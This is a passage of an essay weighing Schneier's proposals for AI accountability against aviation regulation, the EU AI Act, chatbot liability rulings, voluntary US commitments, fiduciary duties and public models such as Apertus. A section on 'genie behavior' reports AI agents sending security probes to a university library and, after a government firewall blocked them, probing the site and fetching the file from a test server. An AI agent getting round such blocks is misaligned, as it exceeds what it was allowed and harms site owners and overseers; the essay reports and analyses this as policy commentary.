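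This kind of confidentiality is hard to maintain when programmes are mandatory. The NTSB wanted every airline to analyse routine data from its flights, but warned that such programmes depend on keeping the data confidential. It could not see how to guarantee confidentiality if the FAA made the programmes mandatory and collected the results.

Governments do not always share what they learn from airline accidents. In Airways Magazine's *IATA Raises Concern Over Missing Accident Reports* (2026), the safety director of the airlines' trade association complained that only about half of the accidents governments investigate get a final report.

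### How safe flying has become, and why

In 2024, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured airline safety by a passenger's risk of dying on a commercial flight. MIT News' *Study* reports their worldwide estimates of one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977, one per 7.9 million in 2008–2017 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. The risk has roughly halved every decade.

Airline safety in 2025 was worse than the trend. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights. Eight were fatal, killing 394 people on board, compared with 244 in 2024. Two crashes, of an Air India jet and of a PSA Airlines jet in the United States, accounted for more than three-quarters of the deaths, according to ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport*. Fatal accidents are so rare that one or two can greatly change a year's figures. Over the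 past decade, the fatal accident rate still improved from one per 3.5 million flights to one per 5.6 million (IATA, *People, Technology, and Standards Together will Drive Safety Improvements*).

Barnett suggests that extensive training, technology such as collision-avoidance systems, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and NTSB all contributed, but the study did not test these explanations. Their effects are also hard to separate. Engineers invented collision-avoidance systems, but Congress made them compulsory on American airliners in 1987, after a mid-air collision over a suburb of Los Angeles, so even airlines that would have preferred to wait had to install them.

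In 2018–2022, passengers were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding in the group of countries with the worst safety records as in the group with the best. Airlines around the world buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft technology can't explain most of that gap. Oversight probably explains part of it, but richer countries also have better airports, air traffic control and training.

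Airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill their customers and staff, destroy expensive aircraft and lead to lawsuits and bad publicity. They also check one another. Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, and other airlines had 2.55. Some of the difference must be due to selection, since careful airlines are more likely to seek an audit and pass it. Reputation and liability should work better for airlines than they did for restaurants in Los Angeles, because an airline cannot hide a crash, while restaurant customers could not see into the kitchen.

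The evidence supports a weaker version of Schneier's point. The safest airlines all operate under strict public oversight, and no country has shown that the other incentives would be enough without it. The evidence does not show what percentage of airline safety is due to regulation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. In both cases a faulty sensor reading triggered flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

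The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft design, so it delegates certification work to the manufacturer's own employees. From 2009, Boeing managed these employees as a unit within the company, and it chose and paid the people who judged its designs for the government. They usually know the design better than any official could, but their managers also have to meet deadlines and control costs.

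Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and gave it little power. In 2016 it extended the software to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far, based on readings from a single sensor. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. The FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need said they did not. Those officials agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Airlines could then move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training, which was one of Boeing's main selling points. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted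 him.

Passengers boarded the MAX for almost two years, although it was not trustworthy, because they trusted airliners in general. Few would have known which model they were on. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency kept the MAX flying with a warning to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix, and did not publish the estimate. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA grounded it two days later, when most of the world had already done so.

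The MAX crashes also barely affect the safety records of the countries with the safest airlines. Barnett and Reig Torra's two safer groups of countries had only one major accident in 2018–2022, in China, so the 346 MAX deaths fall in the group that includes Indonesia and Ethiopia. But an American company designed the aircraft and an American agency, the FAA, certified it, so national fatality rates are a poor guide to how well the FAA supervises manufacturers.

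In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, gave the FAA a say in which Boeing employees do the work it delegates, and banned managers from interfering with them. The redesigned MCAS compares readings from two sensors, and pilots now train for it in a simulator.

The new law concentrated on design, but the next failure was a manufacturing error. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without its four bolts, and no record of the removal existed. The NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training and supervision of its workers, and criticised the FAA's oversight of the factory.

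The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it took over the final sign-off of each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began letting Boeing do the sign-offs again in alternate weeks. It also renewed Boeing's delegated authority in 2025 for three years, so Boeing employees are still doing certification work for the government in 2026, under closer supervision than before the crashes.

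The MAX case is a problem for Schneier's argument but does not refute it. A mature regulator with wide legal powers missed a dangerous change because the company making the change controlled the information about it. AI regulators would begin with less expertise and would probably depend on companies even more. However, the public learned what had happened with the MAX because investigators, prosecutors and Congress could demand flight data and internal messages. Without those institutions, market pressure would have grounded the aircraft eventually, but the public might never have learned why the regulator had approved it.

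### What carries over to AI

Many people feared that competition would push AI developers to neglect safety. Will Hunt's 2020 report, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, found little sign of this in aviation, where companies were adopting AI slowly and mostly for low-risk uses. The report predates ChatGPT and covers an industry that already had a strict regulator. It suggests that strict rules can slow the use of AI where a mistake could kill people, but not that a similar regulator would work for chatbots.

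Aviation has several advantages that AI lacks. Everyone can tell when an aircraft has crashed, but a chatbot can steer its user towards the wrong hotel without anyone noticing. Aircraft designs also change slowly. The 737 MAX descends from a jet that first flew in 1967, while AI companies replace their models within months and can alter them between releases. Even with aviation's slower pace of change, the documents on MCAS fell behind the software.

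The FAA could compare the cost of its pilot-training rule with the benefits because it had a record of past accidents and valued each life saved at about $9 million. No one has a comparable figure for the harm done when an AI assistant misleads a user, or a reliable count of how often that happens. Aviation's cargo exemption shows how much such counts matter, since the same tired pilot falls under different rules depending on how many people are on board.

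Supporters of the aviation model reply that some of its institutions don't need all these conditions. In 2016 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, modelled partly on the NTSB, to investigate serious failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and considers how a reporting system for AI could collect reports of near misses as well as actual harm. NASA's reporting system is a good precedent because it was built for errors that outsiders cannot see. An engineer who notices that a model favours its owner's products could report this long before any user suspected it.

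This reply is persuasive about investigation, which needs only a serious incident and the power to demand evidence, but weaker on reporting. Pilots report their mistakes partly because doing so gives them immunity from having their licences suspended by the FAA. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so they would need protection from dismissal instead. Aviation's immunity also excludes deliberate violations, so a similar rule would not protect engineers who reported building a double agent.

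An investigator would also need something like a flight recorder. Pilots accept a microphone in the cockpit because it records them at work and investigators use it only after something has gone wrong. The equivalent for a personal AI assistant would be a lasting record of its users' conversations, including the most personal ones. Schneier wants limits on that kind of surveillance, so the evidence that could expose a double agent would need protection from the company that holds it.

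## Rules, fiduciary duties and public models for AI

In the 2023 talk, Schneier asks for transparency laws covering when companies use AI, how they train it and what biases it has. He also wants safety laws that govern when AI may "affect the world", officials who can recognise violations, and penalties large enough to change behaviour. He wants all of these laws to bind AI controllers, the people and companies that build, train, deploy or direct AI systems. He argues that AI systems "don't have agency", so a law aimed at the system treats a product as if it were a person. His other proposed remedies are fiduciary duties and publicly built models.

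### The EU AI Act

Schneier says governments, with the European Union "furthest along", are mistakenly regulating AIs rather than the humans behind them. The EU's AI Act was still a draft when he wrote "AI and Trust", but he repeated the criticism in 2025, after it had become law.

Taken literally, the charge is wrong. The Act covers "providers" and "deployers", according to the scope reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). *Article 26*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a person, company or public body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is an organisation or professional that uses one. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions, and employers must tell workers before using such a system on them. Under *article 99*, a provider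 or deployer that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders put the criticism better in *How to build AI for democracy*, an extract from their 2025 book *Rewiring Democracy*. They urge regulators to worry less about a model's size or capabilities and more about the choices people make. The Act does sort AI systems by risk and general-purpose models by capability, so a company's duties depend on the technology. But safety law often works this way. The FAA certifies aircraft designs as well as airlines, and health codes set food temperatures.

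A recent amendment also focuses on human choices, much as Schneier would like. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a provider breaks the ban by marketing a system intended to make such material. A provider also breaks it if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and there are no adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to make such material.

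A bigger problem is that much of the Act does not apply yet. Its first bans took effect in February 2025, its rules for general-purpose models in August 2025 and most of the rest in August 2026. But the same amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules, including the deployers' duties described above, until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

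One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards on how companies should comply. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and have so far published one standard, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only gained time. Schneier could fairly complain instead that the Act does little about double agents, because an ordinary chatbot that recommends hotels is not on the high-risk list.

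### Liability for what chatbots say

Courts can already hold some AI controllers liable under older laws. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears with its search results. The summary had falsely described a publishing house as running subscription scams.

Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that under German law, search engines that only list other people's pages aren't liable until someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly liable because an AI Overview composes new text, including claims found in none of the pages it cites, and Google controls the algorithms. The court also rejected the defence that users can check the answer themselves. Its order is only an interim injunction, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice will take up the question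 in a related case.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the ruling. They also cite a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline later refused. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and lost. Its argument made the category error that Schneier describes. Schneier and Sanders want the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company is liable for what its human writers publish, so it would have a reason to replace them if using AI let it escape that liability.

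One objection is that companies may withdraw useful services. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* points out that Google could drop AI Overviews in Germany, but a chatbot's maker might leave the country altogether because its product consists of little except AI-written answers. Schneier and Sanders accept that many uses of AI agents may become unprofitable, writing, "We're OK with this outcome." They estimate that Google produces 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary.

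Their own comparison with human professionals supports a milder rule. A doctor who gives wrong advice is liable for malpractice only if the advice was negligent. If courts judged chatbots by a similar standard, a company that took reasonable care could avoid liability for many mistakes. An injunction against repeating a particular falsehood would also burden a company less than damages for every error.

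### Voluntary commitments in the United States

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and the federal government has tried to stop states from writing their own AI rules. Sanders and Schneier (2026) report in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that in December 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them.

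The White House has instead relied on voluntary commitments, mainly those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a standard to audit against.

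Two of the companies have also let outside evaluators in. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR and three other organisations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

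These arrangements target AI controllers, as Schneier wants, and let evaluators see what no outsider can. But the companies chose the evaluators and agreed the terms. Boeing also chose the employees who certified its designs, yet the FAA could ground the aircraft when that arrangement failed. An evaluator can publish a critical report, but a company that ignores a voluntary accord faces no fine under it.

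Some politicians want binding rules. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence and create a federal AI agency, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). After the November elections, Schneier and Nathan Sanders, in *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, urged Democrats to curb the power of big technology companies, build AI "that works for everyone" and give people control over where it is used. They would start with data centres, requiring developers to pay for the strain on local communities and match their power use with new clean energy. They cite a survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation.

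### Is a human always responsible?

In arguing for regulating AI's controllers, Schneier assumes that "there is always a human responsible" for what an AI system does. He says this may not be true forever but expects it to hold in the near future.

The law can always make someone answer for an AI system, as the Munich court did with Google, but that person may not be responsible in the sense of having been able to foresee or prevent what the system did. A penalty compensates victims either way, but it changes behaviour only if the system's controllers can find the problem and fix it.

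In the 2023 talk, Schneier briefly discusses the best-known version of this worry, the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the Earth doing so. He calls it "a weird fear" and cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who argues that every corporation's business plan is to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, and that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism. In 2025 he repeated Chiang's comparison but did not call the fear "weird".

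The comparison explains why Schneier cares so much about who owns AI, but it doesn't show that the fear is misplaced. A fine influences a corporation because its managers want to keep the money, but it can influence an AI system only through managers who know how to correct the system.

*I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior* (Schneier, 2026) describes a milder form of the same problem. Schneier uses the term "genie behavior" for AI systems completing a task in ways that the person who set it did not want or intend. He discusses cases that the research firm Transluce found among OpenAI's agents. In May, agents trying to retrieve one photograph from a University of New Mexico library sent seven probes for security weaknesses and a flood of 80 requests. In June, agents looking for a statistic on the cost of skin medicines probed an Australian government website after its firewall blocked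 them. They then got the file, which was public, from an agency test server.

Newspapers said the agents had gone rogue. Schneier objects that this phrase deflects responsibility from whoever prompted the agents, "often the AI companies themselves". He also argues that these incidents were not really hacking. He grants that AI systems occasionally attack other systems on their own, but he is much more worried about human hackers who use AI.

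He is right about who should answer for the agents. It is less clear that OpenAI could have foreseen what they would do, since looking up a statistic does not sound dangerous. The incidents also reached the newspapers only in September, through an outside firm's research, and a penalty cannot deter much if its timing depends on an outsider happening to look.

Schneier can reasonably reply that a company need not predict each act to be at fault. Once agents are known to probe websites that block them, further probing is foreseeable, and the threat of a penalty gives the company a reason to test for it before release. He wants researchers to measure genie behaviour, which would make such tests easier.

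This works for small, repeated harms but not for a disaster so large that no company could pay for it, which is what people who worry about paperclip maximizers have in mind. To prevent such a disaster, someone would have to check the system before its release, as the FAA does with aircraft designs. Schneier seems to call for something similar when he asks for laws on when AI may affect the world. But then the government would be regulating the AI as well as its controller, and his criticism of the EU would be much weaker.

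### Data fiduciaries

Safety rules and liability for false statements would do little about a chatbot that recommends a hotel for a kickback, because the hotel exists, the price is correct and nobody gets hurt. In 2023, Schneier proposed addressing this kind of disloyalty with data fiduciaries, companies legally bound to act in the interest of the people whose data they hold. He reasons that a company whose assistant knows as much about people as their doctor or lawyer does should owe them similar duties.

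The legal scholar Jack Balkin developed the idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). He argued that online companies know a great deal about their users, who know little about the companies and have to trust them. Fiduciary duties usually arise from relationships like this. They also have an advantage under the First Amendment. American courts may treat a limit on what a company does with information as a limit on free speech, but they have long accepted that a lawyer may not exploit a client's secrets.

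Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of such companies already owe fiduciary duties to shareholders. Facebook made its money by collecting data and selling targeted advertising, so real loyalty to users would cost shareholders a large part of their profits. Khan and Pozen doubted that managers could serve both users and shareholders. They also feared that a vague duty of loyalty would distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as breaking up dominant companies.

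Balkin answered in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020) that directors have to pursue profit within the law. If a statute requires loyalty to users, directors can't ignore it for the shareholders' sake, just as they can't ignore a law against pollution. He also saw no reason lawmakers couldn't adopt both fiduciary duties and competition policy.

Balkin's legal argument is stronger, but the conflict of incentives remains. A company that depends on advertising will read its duty of loyalty as narrowly as it can. For example, a strict duty might forbid OpenAI from using past chats to select ads, while a weak one would allow it if the ads were labeled and add little to what OpenAI already promises. The duty would also have to cover the assistant's advice, which is more than the term "data fiduciary" suggests.

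One feature of fiduciary law does suit AI well. A trustee who secretly profits from the position generally has to give up the profit, even if the beneficiary lost nothing. Under a similar rule for chatbots, an investigator would have to find the kickback but not prove that it changed any answer. Payments leave records that auditors know how to read. The rule would be less useful against a company that favours its own products, because no outsider pays for that.

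### Public AI models

Schneier wants public AI models to counterbalance corporate ones, not replace them. He defines public models as those built "by the public for the public", which anyone can build on and which are accountable to voters as well as customers. Being free to use or licensed by a government does not make a corporate model public, and an open-source model does not qualify just because the public may examine and modify it. Neither restaurant inspections nor airline safety is a precedent for public models, since diners can rely on restaurants without the government running any.

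In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (June 2026) compared public AI to a public option in health insurance, a baseline that private companies must match to win business. They preferred it to Senator Sanders's plan for the government to take 50% of the stock in AI companies. They argued that a government that owned the shares would want their price to rise and might loosen its regulations to help. They also distinguished public AI from "sovereign AI", in which a country pays for domestic AI infrastructure without necessarily gaining public control.

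Sanders and Schneier's main example is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. According to their *Rewiring Democracy Now* (2026), it has 70 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training), and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training.

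The final training run took 6 million hours of processor time, and the whole project perhaps 10 million. At commercial rates of $6 to $10 an hour, the computing would cost between $36 million and $100 million. This estimate excludes the salaries of about 20 core staff over six months and the part-time work of about 80 others.

Apertus scored 69.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 78.1% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The best commercial scores that Sanders and Schneier cite are above 92% and 95%. They consider Apertus roughly comparable to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT of 2022. Schneier on Security's *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI* nevertheless puts it only "a year or two behind" the major companies. The comparison with GPT-3.5 implies that Apertus was nearly three years behind when it was released.

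That gap matters less for some jobs than for others. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a newsroom in Basel uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) announced a version that also handles images and audio and is better at reasoning and using software tools. But Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says it is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Apertus can therefore set a baseline for openness, but hardly for quality. People who want the most capable assistant will still have to trust a company.

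Apertus also falls short of Schneier's own definition. Sanders and Schneier admit that it lacks the political oversight citizens expect of a public water or electricity company. The scientists deliberately keep politicians out of their decisions. They wrote a charter of Swiss civic values for the model and surveyed about 140 residents, who agreed with its principles 97% of the time on average. They then used Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to score how well Apertus followed the charter. Apertus is also not entirely safe from commercial incentives, because the non-profit service that offers it to the public runs partly on donated computing power and has said it will explore advertising to support itself.

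More political control would revive fears of government abuse. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders concede that a public model could be nationalistic or oppressive and that people might not trust their own government with it. They answer that voters have more say over a democratic government than over a corporation, especially one with little competition. Elections do give voters that say, but it is unusually dangerous for a government to run an assistant that knows its users' secrets. When Schneier and Sanders criticised OpenAI for not telling the police about a Canadian shooter's chats before the attack, one reader asked whether a nationalised AI would secretly watch everyone.

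People can download Apertus and run it on their own machines, which is the best protection because neither a company nor the state sees the conversation. Schneier's 2023 definition of public models included this ability for individuals to own and run them. The full model needs expensive hardware, but the Swiss team has also released 16 smaller ones.

Schneier conceded in 2025 that governments have trouble regulating corporations at all. Public models could also help here, because a government that cannot control the AI companies might still give its citizens an alternative to them. But it would have to keep paying for new versions, and not every government does. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch, but the more recent ones are largely adaptations of models from Google and Alibaba. Sanders and Schneier reported in February that an upcoming version would build on Apertus.
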